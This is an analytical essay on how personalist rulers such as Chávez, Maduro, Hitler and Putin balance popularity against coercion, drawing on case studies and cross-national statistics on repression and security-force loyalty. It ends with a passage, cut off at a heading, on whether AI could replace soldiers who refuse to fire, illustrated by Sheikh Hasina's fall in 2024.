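Chávez was a lieutenant colonel who had gone to prison for leading a failed coup in 1992. He won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 per cent of the vote, then bypassed a hostile congress by asking voters to approve a constituent assembly. His allies took about 95 per cent of its seats, far more than their share of the vote. The constitution they wrote in 1999 lengthened the president's term to six years, allowed immediate re-election, abolished the senate and ended the legislature's role in promoting senior military officers. In 2004 his majority in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters. In 2009 Judge María Lourdes Afiuni released a banker who was awaiting trial. Police arrested her the same day, and Chávez demanded on television that she serve thirty years in prison.

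Chávez owed much of his popularity to oil revenue. The price of oil rose from around $10 a barrel at his first election to more than $100 in 2008, and he spent the money on subsidised food, housing, and clinics staffed by Cuban doctors. On Sundays he talked to the nation for hours on his own television programme, taking calls and announcing decisions on air. Many poor Venezuelans felt he was the first president who spoke as they did. They also received the food and medical care, so nobody can cleanly separate their devotion to him from the effect of his spending.

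Opposing Chávez had consequences, though usually not prison. More than three million people signed petitions for a vote to remove him, and an allied legislator published their names. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues later found that the signers' earnings fell by about 5 per cent after the list was published. Chávez won the 2004 recall vote with 59 per cent. He narrowly lost a referendum on wider powers in 2007, accepted the result, and persuaded voters to abolish term limits in 2009.

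### The coup of April 2002

Chávez nearly lost power in April 2002. On 11 April, after a long dispute over his control of the state oil company, several hundred thousand people marched towards the presidential palace in Caracas, and gunfire killed nineteen people from both camps. Chávez ordered the army to deploy under a riot plan, but the general in charge refused. Soldiers had killed hundreds of civilians in Caracas in 1989, and few officers wanted to repeat that. By that night the high command had turned against Chávez and taken him prisoner.

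The next day Pedro Carmona, head of the main business federation, declared himself president and dissolved the National Assembly and the supreme court, which alienated many officers who had wanted Chávez gone. General Raúl Baduel, an old friend of Chávez who commanded the paratroopers in Maracay, refused to recognise Carmona. Huge crowds came down from the poor hillside districts of Caracas and surrounded the palace. On 13 April the palace guard, which Carmona had not replaced, retook the building, and loyal soldiers flew Chávez home from a Caribbean island before dawn the next day.

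Chávez needed Baduel and the guard because the crowds could not have freed him from the island where he was held. But the crowds showed wavering officers that Carmona could stay in power only if troops fired on civilians, which the army had just refused to do for Chávez. His supporters in the streets of Caracas helped to reverse a coup that had already succeeded, whereas historians can only guess whether Hitler's admirers deterred his generals from attempting one.

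Chávez then sought to secure the army's loyalty by retiring suspect officers and promoting loyal ones. *Crímenes de lesa humanidad* (2025), a report by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Venezuela, describes two laws that changed the armed forces. The first, in 2005, added "Bolivarian", the name of Chávez's political movement, to their title. The second, in 2008, extended the word to every branch and created a militia, which gave him armed civilians outside the generals' usual chain of command. Reuters reported in 2019 that his government also signed agreements in 2008 that let Cuban advisers reorganise military intelligence to watch Venezuela's own soldiers. Baduel rose to defence minister, but he opposed the 2007 referendum, soon went to prison, and died in custody in 2021.

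### Choosing Maduro

Chávez had cancer when he won re-election in October 2012 with 55 per cent of the vote. That December he told television viewers to elect Maduro, his vice-president and a former bus driver, if he could not go on. Weber had listed nomination by the leader as one way charisma can pass to a successor. After Chávez died in March 2013, Maduro campaigned as his son and apostle, and said that Chávez's spirit had visited him as a small bird.

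Maduro beat Henrique Capriles in April by 50.6 per cent to 49.1, six months after Chávez had beaten Capriles by almost eleven points. The broadcasters, the patronage and the oil price had hardly changed, so the drop of four or five points in the government's vote is probably the best available measure of how much support Chávez's personal appeal still added. This estimate may be too low, because mourning for Chávez helped Maduro, or too high, because a devaluation in February had pushed up prices.

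Those few points were the government's margin of victory. Chávez could usually win an honest count, but Maduro soon could not, and in December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. Maduro's allies packed the supreme court again before the new members took their seats, and in 2016 officials blocked a vote on removing him. In 2017 he created a constituent assembly that never wrote a constitution but took over the legislature's powers, as la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) reports. Its first head was Delcy Rodríguez, who later succeeded him.

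### Protests, police killings and arrests

Forty-three people died in protests over crime, shortages and inflation in the first half of 2014. Prosecutors investigated 124 deaths linked to the protests of April to July 2017. The United Nations human rights office attributed at least 46 of these to the security forces and 27 to colectivos, armed civilian groups that support the government. It could not determine who caused the rest. UN News' *Venezuela’s National Guard linked to killings, torture and repression, UN probe finds* (2025) describes guardsmen firing indiscriminately, aiming at vital parts of the body and using projectiles altered to do more harm.

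Police killed many more people away from the protests. In 2017 Maduro launched a special police force, the FAES, which raided poor neighbourhoods. The government recorded 5,287 killings for "resistance to authority" in 2018, according to a 2019 report by the UN human rights office, and relatives described officers shooting unarmed young men and planting weapons on them. Not all of these killings were political. The police said they were fighting crime, and they had also killed many suspects under Chávez. But the UN office suspected that the raids were also meant to frighten districts that had begun to turn against the government. If even one killing in a hundred had that purpose, Venezuela was an exception to the general decline in political killings.

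The last large wave of arrests followed the election of 28 July 2024. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing the tally sheets. The opposition published copies from most polling stations, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. Protests broke out the next day. Of the 25 people who died, 24 were shot, and most were under thirty and from poor neighbourhoods, according to Global Issues' *Venezuela* (2024). In 2002, people from such neighbourhoods had filled the streets to bring Chávez back. JURIST's *Venezuela continues unchecked mass political persecution, UN report finds* (2025) reports that the National Guard and the army fired live ammunition at protesters in Maracay, where Baduel had held out for Chávez in 2002.

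The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Venezuela's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025) describes how the authorities processed more than 2,220 detainees, including at least 218 children. Informers known as "cooperating patriots" supplied names. Four terrorism courts held group hearings by video, including one for 103 people. By March 2025 prosecutors said they had released 2,006 people, though the human rights group Foro Penal could confirm only 1,399. Those released had to report regularly to a court and keep quiet about their cases, which kept them afraid without filling the prisons. Later arrests clustered around political events. Of 200 that the mission documented between January and August 2025, 84 came around Maduro's inauguration and 42 around the May elections.

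### How much the oil collapse explains

Venezuela's economy shrank by more than 75 per cent between 2013 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). Oil prices and production fell, and American sanctions made things worse from 2019. Few rulers could have stayed popular through that. But if falling income fully explained repression, repression should have risen when the economy shrank and eased when it recovered.

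| Period | Economy | Challenge | Government response or toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Output fell by about 16% in two years | Coup, then a two-month oil strike | About 18,000 oil workers dismissed |
| Early 2014 | Oil near $100 a barrel, inflation above 50% | Street protests | 43 deaths |
| April–July 2017 | Deep in collapse | Protests against the loss of the legislature's powers | 124 deaths |
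| July 2024 | Growing again since 2021 | Disputed election | 25 deaths, more than 2,220 detained |

The protests of 2014 came before the oil price fell, and the arrests of 2024 came during a recovery. Both fit an explanation based on lost votes better than one based on lost income. The deaths in 2017 fit either. The economy still mattered in 2024, because about 73 per cent of people lived in poverty and a few years of growth had reversed only a small part of their losses.

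Chávez got through his own slump with less force, but he was helped by oil prices that were rising by 2004, and Maduro had no such help. Chávez also caused some of the later collapse by dismissing the oil company's engineers, seizing private firms and borrowing heavily while oil was expensive. He died before the price fell, so we can't know whether his followers would have stayed with him through the collapse. The 2013 election result suggests that some had already left the government after his death, and the slump probably explains most of the much larger losses of support afterwards. Emigration then made those who stayed easier to police. By the end of 2024, some 7.9 million people had left, more than a fifth of all Venezuelans.

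### How Maduro kept the officers

Maduro kept the army's support after he lost the public's. The Congressional Research Service reports that he, like Chávez, let officers profit from drug trafficking, gold and extortion. He also put them in charge of food distribution and gave the armed forces their own mining and oil company. Officers with illegal income had reason to stay loyal to him, because under a new government they would lose the money and might go to prison.

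Military counter-intelligence monitored the armed forces. In April 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom the United States and dozens of other governments recognised as president, stood outside an air base with a few dozen soldiers and called on the army to rise up. The head of the civilian intelligence service defected, but no large unit followed. In June, military counter-intelligence agents arrested a navy captain, Rafael Acosta Arévalo, who appeared in court a week later in a wheelchair and died within hours. Maduro was also careful with the heads of both intelligence services. When he replaced them in October 2024, he put one in charge of the state telephone company and gave the other, Gustavo González López, a senior job in the state oil company.

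### The capture of January 2026 and after

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces seized Maduro and his wife in Caracas and took them to New York to face drug charges. The raid lasted about two and a half hours and killed dozens of Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cuban military and security personnel, some of whom had reportedly been guarding him. No revolt brought Maduro back as one had brought back Chávez, but this is weak evidence about his popularity because supporters in Caracas could not have freed him from an American jail.

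Delcy Rodríguez, the vice-president, took over with the support of President Donald Trump, who reportedly warned that she would fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Her government has since let the United States control Venezuela's oil sales and the proceeds. Diosdado Cabello, who arguably controls the colectivos, stayed on as interior minister. González López came back from the oil company to become defence minister.

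Repression eased after Maduro's capture, but the apparatus behind it remained. More than 800 political prisoners were released between January and May under an amnesty that excluded many military officers. Global Issues' *Repression continues in Venezuela in the face of ‘appalling’ human rights violations* (2026) reports that between 379 and 500 people were still in detention in September. UN investigators had learned of 64 new cases of torture since the capture, and found that 19 officials they had earlier linked to grave abuses still held important posts. According to ABC Color's *Misión ONU alerta que aparato represivo en Venezuela sigue intacto* (2026), the colectivos, which the investigators consider a central part of the state's repressive apparatus, had not been disarmed.

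The figures for new arrests seem to conflict. UN News' *Venezuela’s repressive State apparatus ‘intact’ despite leadership change* (2026) reports at least 87 political detentions in roughly the first two months after the capture. Civil society groups recorded 214 between September 2025 and July 2026, but only about 13 of those were in 2026. The most likely reason is that the groups left out most of the brief arrests that police now use to intimidate activists.

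Rodríguez has also dropped much of what Chávez stood for. In October she said she would return some nationalised property to its former owners, according to Orinoco Tribune's *Delcy Rodríguez Plans to Return Nationalized Assets to the Private Sector*. The change has divided the ruling party, but the generals and police chiefs still serve her, so their loyalty can't have depended much on Chávez's socialism. She also stayed in power after earthquakes killed more than 6,100 people in June, although the slow rescue effort angered many Venezuelans.

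The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile on 25 October and is demanding elections in 2027. Rodríguez has promised elections without giving a date, while the State Department expects her to leave the presidency in 2027, as MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports. In December, Rodríguez announced pardons for people involved in political violence, according to dnoticias.pt's *Delcy Rodríguez anuncia indultos em casos de violência política* (2026), but Machado was still not part of the negotiations.

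### The four questions for Chávez and Maduro

Chávez mainly had to coerce people in positions of power, such as oil managers, judges and disloyal officers, and he could usually dismiss them instead of jailing them. During the April 2002 coup, a brigade of paratroopers and the palace guard were enough to save him. His bond with supporters won elections and brought out the crowds that made the coup hard to defend. His death caused no succession struggle because the party and the army accepted Maduro, his chosen successor.

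Maduro had to coerce soldiers, organised opponents and eventually the poor districts that had once supported Chávez. He had about 120,000 active troops and guardsmen, or one for every 220 people, as well as the police, the intelligence services, the militia and the colectivos. Chávez had created or rebuilt much of this apparatus when he hardly needed it. The cult of Chávez helped Maduro through his first election and gave the party a common language, but it did not win him the 2024 election. He survived three waves of protest and an appeal to the army to overthrow him. Only a foreign raid removed him, and two days later his vice-president was sworn in with most of his ministers and generals still in their posts.

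## What the cases share, and what cross-national statistics show

Eleven rulers in nine countries used very different amounts of force, and the most popular did not always use the least.

| Ruler | Whom he had to coerce | Agents of coercion | What the cult or propaganda achieved | What happened in a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | Workers' parties and unions, then the SA's leaders | One Gestapo employee for every 9,000 people in 1937, but one block warden or helper for every 40 by 1939 | Freed him from his conservative allies and shifted blame to local party bosses | His popularity collapsed after Stalingrad, and terror helped the regime last two more years |
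| Joseph Stalin | Peasants, then by choice almost anyone | One state security officer for every 6,500 people in 1937 | Shifted blame to his police chief | His colleagues asked him to lead the war after the invasion of 1941 |
| Mao Zedong | His own colleagues, then the Red Guards | Unpaid students, then one soldier for every 260 people | Let him attack his party from outside | He survived the Wuhan mutiny and Lin Biao's flight |
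| Hafez al-Assad | Rivals in the party and army, then the Muslim Brotherhood | About one intelligence employee for every 257 people | Showed who obeyed, with little belief | His troops crushed the Hama revolt of 1982 |
| Bashar al-Assad | A national uprising | At least one soldier or agent for every 70 people in 2011 | Gave conscripts no reason to fight | He survived 2011 with foreign help, but his army dissolved in 2024 |
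| Lee Kuan Yew | Opposition politicians and critics | No comparable figure | Friendly media supported a strong economic record | He faced no comparable shock |
| Alberto Fujimori | Guerrillas, and a Congress that he closed | Army and death squads, with no comparable figure | Bribed television owners hid corruption | He fell within three months of a bribery video |
| Viktor Orbán | Hardly anyone | Ordinary police with no political role | Helped him win elections under favourable rules | He lost an election in 2026 and left |
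| Vladimir Putin | Organised opponents, then critics of the war | One police officer or guardsman for every 140 people | Kept discontent private and scattered | Most troops neither joined nor stopped the mutiny of 2023 |
| Hugo Chávez | Managers, judges and disloyal officers, mostly by dismissal | A paratroop brigade and the palace guard in 2002 | Won elections and brought out crowds | He was back in office two days after a coup |
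| Nicolás Maduro | Soldiers, protesters and poor districts | One soldier or guardsman for every 220 people, plus police and armed civilians | Helped him win once, in 2013 | He survived three waves of protest, then American forces seized him |

The ratios in the third column cover different organisations, so they cannot be used to rank the rulers. But they show that a large force is not enough, since Bashar al-Assad had one and could not put down the revolt of 2011.

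### Patterns and exceptions

In most of these crises, the ruler survived if armed men obeyed him or at least stayed out of the fight. Maduro kept power in 2019 because no large unit answered Juan Guaidó's appeal, and Bashar lost it in 2024 because his soldiers went home. Popular support helped when it changed what officers did, as in Caracas in 2002. An election removed Orbán and a scandal removed Fujimori, so neither fits the pattern.

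Popular support also let rulers use somewhat less coercion, though mostly against ordinary citizens. Hitler and Putin could leave much of the public alone while the police dealt with organised opponents. Maduro, who had lost many of Chávez's voters, used far more force than Chávez had, which fits Wintrobe's idea that a ruler with more loyalty needs less repression. Stalin and Mao do not fit this idea, because they killed huge numbers of people while their personality cults were strong. Putin fits it only partly, since his approval and political imprisonment both rose after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

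Several rulers, including Chávez, also had the police and troops before they needed them, so few arrests under a popular ruler do not mean that he has little coercive capacity, although Orbán did have little.

All eleven men ruled for at least ten years, which is unusual. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report in *Personalism in Dictatorships* that dictators stay in office for less than nine years on average, with a median of five. Studying famous rulers who lasted can show how a method works, but to estimate how often it fails, we need data on the many obscure ones.

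### Scoring personal power year by year

Researchers used to give each dictatorship one label, such as military, party-based or personalist, for as long as it lasted, which hid any personalisation over time. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz therefore built an index of personalisation that scores every dictator for each year from 1946 to 2010.

Four of the index's eight items concern the government and the party: whether the leader gives out posts for personal loyalty, has founded his own party since taking power, chooses the party's executive committee, and has reduced that committee to approving his decisions. The other four concern force: whether he personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty, has set up armed units loyal to himself, and has jailed or killed officers without a fair trial. A statistical model turns the answers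 into a score between 0 and 1.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that the average score rose fairly steadily over the period. They also find that new dictators take control of the armed forces faster than they take control of the party, which suggests that the dictators too see armed men as the greater danger. The scores depend on judgement. For example, they date Mao's personal control of the military to 1964, although he dismissed one defence minister and chose another in 1959.

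Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) used yearly data of this kind in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* and found that repression increases as a leader concentrates power in his own hands. They expect repression to become more common in dictatorships as personal rule spreads.

This can be true even though Guriev and Treisman found that dictators who took office in the 2000s killed and jailed fewer people than earlier ones. Suppose that in the 1980s repression averaged 50 points under collective leaderships and 60 under personal rulers, who ran three dictatorships in ten. Suppose also that by the 2000s both averages had fallen by 30 points, perhaps because there were fewer civil wars, but personal rulers ran six dictatorships in ten. Average repression across all dictatorships would have halved, from 53 points to 26, although personal rulers would still be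 more repressive than collective leaderships. A citizen whose leader was getting rid of his colleagues should then expect more arrests, even if dictators as a group were making fewer.

The link between personal power and repression may look stronger than it is because the two measures overlap. When a ruler has twenty colonels shot without trial, the index of personal power records a purge, and a human rights score may record the same deaths as repression. The link is also less clear in comparisons between countries than in changes within one country. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) remark in *The Personalist Penalty* that personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than those with strong institutions. East Germany's ruling party, for example, ran one of the most intrusive secret police forces in history without a personal ruler like Stalin.

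### Loyal forces and the risk of an uprising

In *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (2022), Chin, Song and Wright give the most detailed statistics on the people who carry out coercion. They distinguish a force's capacity to repress from its willingness to do so. They expect officers whom the ruler picked for family, tribe or loyalty to be more willing, because they have more to lose under a successor, as Syria's Alawite officers did.

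The measure of security-force personalisation uses five indicators. The appendix to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* gives statistics for a nearly identical version, from which we can work out how likely the practice behind each indicator is under different rulers.

| Indicator | Under a ruler with average personal control | Under a ruler one standard deviation higher |
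|---|---|---|
| Personally controls the security services | 64% | 89% |
| Promotes officers for loyalty or group membership, or forces many others to retire | 37% | 85% |
| Has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself | 32% | 61% |
| Has jailed or killed officers without a fair trial | 25% | 84% |
| Fills high offices as he likes, having taken power with military backing | 13% | 35% |

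Purges and promotions distinguish strong personal rulers from weaker ones most clearly, and a ruler who has purged his officers once is coded as having done so for the rest of his time in office. The last indicator counts only rulers who came to power with the army's backing, so a civilian party boss scores zero on it even if he gives every high office to relatives.

Chin and colleagues then looked for the start of major, mainly non-violent protest campaigns that drew at least 1,000 people. Such campaigns began in only 3.8 per cent of the years that countries spent under dictatorship between 1946 and 2010. In their main models, one standard deviation more security-force personalisation reduces the yearly risk of such a campaign starting by 1.4 to 1.8 "per cent".

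They mean percentage points, since their appendix describes a fall from 5.5 per cent to between 3 and 3.5 per cent as a reduction of "over 2 percent". A cut of 1.4 to 1.8 points from a yearly risk of 3.8 per cent removes between a third and a half of the risk, whereas a cut of 1.4 per cent would be too small to notice. If the risk were the same every year, a ruler's chance of facing at least one uprising in ten years would fall from about 32 per cent to around 20.

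The risk falls from about 5.5 per cent where the ruler has little personal control of his forces to 3.5 per cent where he has a moderate amount, and hardly falls after that. A dictator who has placed loyal men in the main commands seems to gain little more protection from protest by giving every colonel's post to a relative, though he may still want to do so to guard against a coup.

The effect probably has two causes. Loyal police break up small groups before they can grow, and people who expect the police to shoot are less willing to protest. Each person must also guess whether others will be too frightened to join, as in Kuran's model of revolt. In Turkmenistan, President Saparmurat Niyazov purged the security services he had inherited from the Soviet Union and gave key posts to members of his own clan. When a few hundred people protested in July 1995, his forces dispersed them before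 the protest could spread.

Chin and colleagues checked their result in many ways, and it nearly always held. In a simple comparison, the yearly risk was 3.4 per cent in the more personalised half of the sample and 4.6 per cent in the other half, a smaller gap than the models suggest. Some of their tests sensibly compare each regime only with itself at other times, because countries such as Syria and Singapore differ in much more than policing. But those tests rely on only the 75 of 280 regimes that crossed from one half of the sample to the other.

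Their study of repression covers 181 protest campaigns in 111 regimes and 81 countries. They compared each government's repression in the year a campaign began with its record over the previous three years, so that earlier repression would not count as a response to the protest. Repression was higher where the ruler had personalised his forces more. The effect was strongest in the first year and had disappeared by about the fifth, although few campaigns last that long.

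Loyal officers are often less competent, as Egorov and Sonin argue, but dispersing an unarmed crowd takes little competence. A mercenary who had served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya recalled that when his unit killed three or four people at the front of a crowd, the rest ran away. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko had filled the security services with loyalists, including his eldest son. The services arrested at least 30,000 people during the protests of 2020 and 2021 and showed no sign of abandoning him.

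The data begin after the Second World War and end in 2010, so they leave out Hitler, the Great Terror, the Syrian uprising, Maduro and the mutiny against Putin. The statistics are a useful check on the cases because they come mostly from other events, but they can't show whether phones and social media have since made loyal police less effective.

### When people protest anyway

Grundholm (2020), in *Taking it personal?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He also compared autocracies around the world over time, and found that concentrating power makes a dictator safer from his own allies but more vulnerable to challengers outside the regime. The danger appears once many people have mobilised. In *Dilemmas of Dictatorial Rule*, a summary of his doctoral research, Grundholm explains that men who once belonged to the regime may then desert and join the opposition's leaders, and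 there are many such men when a ruler has pushed his colleagues aside.

Chin and colleagues say their findings contrast starkly with his, but they study whether an uprising begins, how harshly the government responds and whether democracy follows, while he studies whether the dictator falls. Gaddafi's fate in 2011 illustrates the difference. His clansmen in the air force and the senior army command largely stayed loyal, but other units defected, and he was overthrown and killed in a civil war that did not lead to lasting democracy.

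Selection could also produce both results. Suppose that a country with ordinary police has five uprisings a century, and that only one has enough support to overthrow the ruler. If loyal police deterred two of the four weak ones, there would be three uprisings a century. The share that succeed would rise from one in five to one in three, although the ruler would be overthrown no more often than before.

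Some of the danger is probably real and comes from desertion. Chin and colleagues find that personalised security forces are more likely to suffer defections once protests have begun. Favouring some units gives the others a grievance and less to lose by defecting, as in Syria in 2011.

Such splits may help explain why democracy seldom follows. Chin and colleagues found that dictatorships became democracies 103 times, or in roughly 2 per cent of years. An increase of one standard deviation in the personalisation of security forces reduced that chance by between just under 1 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the method. The smaller estimates are easier to believe because the larger ones exceed the average chance itself. There was no sign that personalisation protected regimes from collapse through coups or rebellions, and it may have made such collapses more likely.

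A ruler who personalises his forces therefore seems to face fewer protests but a worse crisis if one comes. Many rulers would accept that trade-off, particularly if they fear their generals more than protesters.

### Protests against the leader himself

Popular support can also create a need for force if it rests on the leader's person. *Thin-skinned Leaders* (Keremoğlu, Hellmeier and Weidmann, 2022) classified newspaper reports of mass protests in autocracies between 2003 and 2015 by the protesters' grievances. It then compared government responses across leaders who claimed to rule on different grounds. According to PoliSciData's *Dictators Repress More When Legitimacy Comes From Their Own Persona*, leaders who claimed a personal right to rule reacted with disproportionate repression when protesters attacked that claim directly. Governments that based their claim on a party or an institution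 reacted less strongly.

A ruling party can respond to such a protest by changing its leader, but a ruler who presents himself as irreplaceable does not have that option. A ruler's personality cult also creates new offences for the police to pursue, such as joking about Hitler in Nazi Germany.

In Wintrobe's model, loyalty reduces the need for repression, and this may still hold in quiet years. But when people start to mock the leader, the same source of loyalty seems to make repression more urgent. Another possible explanation is that leaders who claim a personal right to rule also have tighter control of the police, and repress more because they can. Newspapers also miss small protests, especially those that the police stop early.

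### Why officials praise the leader

Baturo and Khokhlov (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, argue that a cult can help a leader gain power as well as result from it, though scholars often treat a cult as a sign that he has already won. Officials flatter a man who can ruin them, as in Stalin's case, but a leader can also start a cult to gain power over officials, as in Mao's revival in the 1960s. If leaders commonly use personal praise to escape their colleagues' control, a cult may be an early warning that the checks on a leader are about to weaken.

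Baturo and Khokhlov count 282 references to Stalin by 187 speakers at the Soviet party congress of December 1927, or about 1.5 each, and one speaker felt free to disagree mildly with him. By the congress of 1939, officials were thanking him for raising a whole generation of party workers. Most of the delegates to the previous congress had been arrested by then, which gave officials an obvious reason to praise him.

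Fear is only one of the reasons for such praise. To separate fear from the other reasons, the two researchers analysed more than 1,000 annual speeches that Russian governors gave to their regional parliaments between 2007 and 2023. Governors mentioned Putin more after the police had arrested prominent officials in their own regions, and also when his poll ratings were high. Economic growth and oil prices made no clear difference.

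The second result suggests that a ruler who is popular with the public can rely less on money and threats to keep the elite loyal. A governor who sees that the public likes Putin expects him to last, and so has more reason to support him. But governors praise Putin more out of both fear and confidence, so he cannot tell from their praise how loyal they are, which is Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma. Baturo and Khokhlov do not think that Russia had developed a full personality cult, and governors may have been following instructions from Moscow.

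Sometimes a leader's colleagues build the cult before he dominates them. PoliSciData's *How Elites Build Founding Leader Cults by Humanizing the Nation* describes how Schuler and co-authors (2025) traced the early cults of founding leaders in Vietnam, China and Indonesia. They argue that rival members of the elite promoted one man's image because people find it easier to love a person than an abstraction such as the nation, and that these rivals expected to benefit from that attachment too.

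They were also taking a risk. Liu Shaoqi led the praise of Mao's thought at the Chinese party congress of 1945, and in 1966 Mao used his own fame to destroy Liu. Ho Chi Minh remained revered in Vietnam while other party leaders increasingly made the decisions. A cult does not always produce personal rule, and whether it does may depend on who controls the army and the party's appointments. A founder's cult took hold in all three countries, so these cases can't show how often elites tried to create one and failed.

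### Weaker growth, weaker claims

A ruler who lacks charm can try to win support through prosperity, but growth figures from Blattman and colleagues give reason to doubt that he will achieve it. Between 1961 and 2010, personalist autocracies grew by an average of 1.37 per cent a year, compared with 2.31 per cent for autocracies with strong institutions and 2.4 per cent for democracies. Over fifty years, an economy roughly doubles at 1.37 per cent and triples at 2.31 per cent.

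Poor and unstable countries may be more likely to end up with personal rulers, so simple averages could mislead. Blattman and colleagues instead compared each country's growth under different kinds of government, allowing for the slumps that often come before a change. They used eight definitions of autocracy and six measures of personal rule. Autocracies grew more slowly than democracies under some definitions but not all, and where they did, the shortfall was concentrated in the personalist ones. The likely causes are some mixture of poor public services, conflict and low private investment, since investors have reason to hold back where nothing stops the ruler from taking their factories.

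The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Blattman and colleagues warn that cross-country comparisons rarely prove causes. If their findings hold, though, personal rule damages support that depends on results. Lee's government in Singapore earned support through growth, and they count it among the institutionalised autocracies. Personal rulers can still be lucky, as Chávez and Putin were when years of high oil prices gave them money to spend without having to persuade anyone to invest.

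### What came first, and who is missing

In most of these studies, personal control may lead to repression, but repression could also partly explain personal control. A leader can use repression to gain control, as Stalin did in the 1920s when the secret police arrested his rivals' followers. Measuring control on 1 January and repression over the year that follows helps establish which came first, but it doesn't show which caused the other if the leader planned both together.

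A third event may also increase both a ruler's personal control and his use of arrests. In 1975 some of Gaddafi's fellow officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He cut the ruling council from twelve members to five and started putting members of his tribe, and later his family, in charge of the army and security services. He would probably have arrested more people after the failed coup even if he had not tightened his personal control. A study that measured only his control and his arrests could wrongly attribute the whole increase in arrests to his growing control.

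Popularity is another possible common cause. A well-liked ruler faces few protests, and he can replace his generals with friends because the generals dare not move against him. His friends in the army would then appear to have prevented the protests. Researchers cannot easily rule this out, because most dictatorships since 1946 have no honest opinion polls.

Rulers who fall quickly distort the figures in another way. Of the 466 dictators in the data that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use, 93 took no steps towards personal rule. Excluding two long-serving exceptions, they lasted an average of 2.7 years. This may mean that dictators who share power soon lose it, but a dictator whom the army removes after eight months has had little time to concentrate power.

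The figures on purges have the same problem. Seven dictators purged their officers first, without taking any other step to control the military at the same time, and lasted 3.7 years on average. Another 29 took a different step first and purged later, and they lasted 16 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges work better as a second step. But the second group purged, on average, almost six years after their first step. A dictator who planned a later purge but was overthrown before carrying it out is not counted in this group, so its average survival was bound to be long.

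Successful deterrence is hard to count because it leaves no event to record. Chin and colleagues estimate that a major uprising begins each year in about three of every hundred dictatorships with highly personalised security forces. If those forces were much less loyal, the figure would be five or six. By these estimates, loyalty prevents two or three uprisings a year, though nobody can say in which countries, and about 95 of the hundred would have been quiet either way. Because the estimates compare loyal forces with less loyal ones, they do not show how many of those 95 would have stayed quiet if their rulers had had no forces at all.

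## AI in place of soldiers, police and informers

Even the harshest rulers have needed thousands of people to watch, arrest and shoot for them, and those people can refuse. In Bangladesh in August 2024, most soldiers would not fire on a march into the capital, and Sheikh Hasina lost power that afternoon after fifteen years. AI could weaken this check if machines did the soldiers' work and always obeyed. So far AI is much better at watching people than at using force against them, and a ruler can't yet count on it to obey.

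### Why Sheikh Hasina fell

Hasina had been prime minister since January 2009. The Christian Science Monitor describes her government as personalised, with one party in control and founding myths about her father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, at its centre. He led Bangladesh to independence from Pakistan in 1971, and army officers killed him in 1975. According to New Lines Magazine's *In Bangladesh, a Personality Cult Gives Way After Student Protests*, the constitution required government offices and schools to hang his portrait, and other independence leaders almost vanished from official history. In 2021 paramilitaries arrested a villager while he was criticising Hasina and her father in a live Facebook video.

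In June 2024 the High Court restored a rule that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of people who had fought for independence. Rahman had introduced such quotas in 1972, and they favoured families loyal to Hasina's party, the Awami League. Students, who faced high unemployment, protested. In mid-July Hasina called them *razakars*, after a militia that had helped Pakistan's army to kill civilians in 1971. The students chanted the word back at her, along with "dictator". Her use of the official story of 1971, which was meant to discredit her opponents, helped to turn the protests over jobs into protests against her.

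Hasina's party sent its student wing to attack the protesters, and the police and then the paramilitaries joined in. On 18 July the government shut down the internet, and the next evening she declared a curfew and deployed 27,000 soldiers, about one for every 6,300 people. *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), estimates that as many as 1,400 people were killed between 15 July and 5 August, most of them by weapons that state forces normally carry. The authorities arrested more than 11,700 people. The police reported 44 officers killed, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025).

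Gunfire scattered a crowd in Libya in 2011, but it later failed to clear the streets in Bangladesh. A police commander there told the home affairs minister that when his men shot someone, "that is the only one who falls. The rest do not budge."

Hundreds of thousands of people set out for central Dhaka on 5 August. The army and the border guards were supposed to block the roads, by force if necessary, but they mostly stood aside. One official said the border guards let 10,000 to 15,000 protesters an hour through points they should have closed. The police, who seem not to have been told that the others were standing aside, kept firing, and close to 400 people died that day. At about two o'clock a military helicopter flew Hasina out of the city.

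Accounts differ about how much warning Hasina had. OHCHR reports that the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, and other commanders assured her late on 4 August that they could hold Dhaka. *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) cites two serving officers who said that Zaman and his generals decided that night not to fire on civilians, and an Indian official who said that Zaman then informed her office. He may have changed his mind after meeting her, or he may have told her what she wanted to hear.

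The reasons for the refusal are clearer. Junior officers had told Zaman at a large meeting on 3 August that they did not want to shoot their fellow citizens, and some worried that the United Nations would exclude the army from peacekeeping missions. A retired brigadier told Reuters that the troops were uneasy because they were out on the streets and could see what was happening. Zaman was related to Hasina by marriage. Rulers rely on such ties when they personalise their forces, but this one did not prevent the refusal.

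In July, army units had shielded police who were killing protesters, and OHCHR documented three occasions on which soldiers themselves fired at crowds, one of them on the morning of 5 August. Hasina could still find people willing to kill for her that day, but too few to stop a crowd of that size. Machines would therefore not have needed to replace all her forces to change the outcome; blocking the roads that the soldiers left open might have been enough.

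### The argument that rulers could do without people

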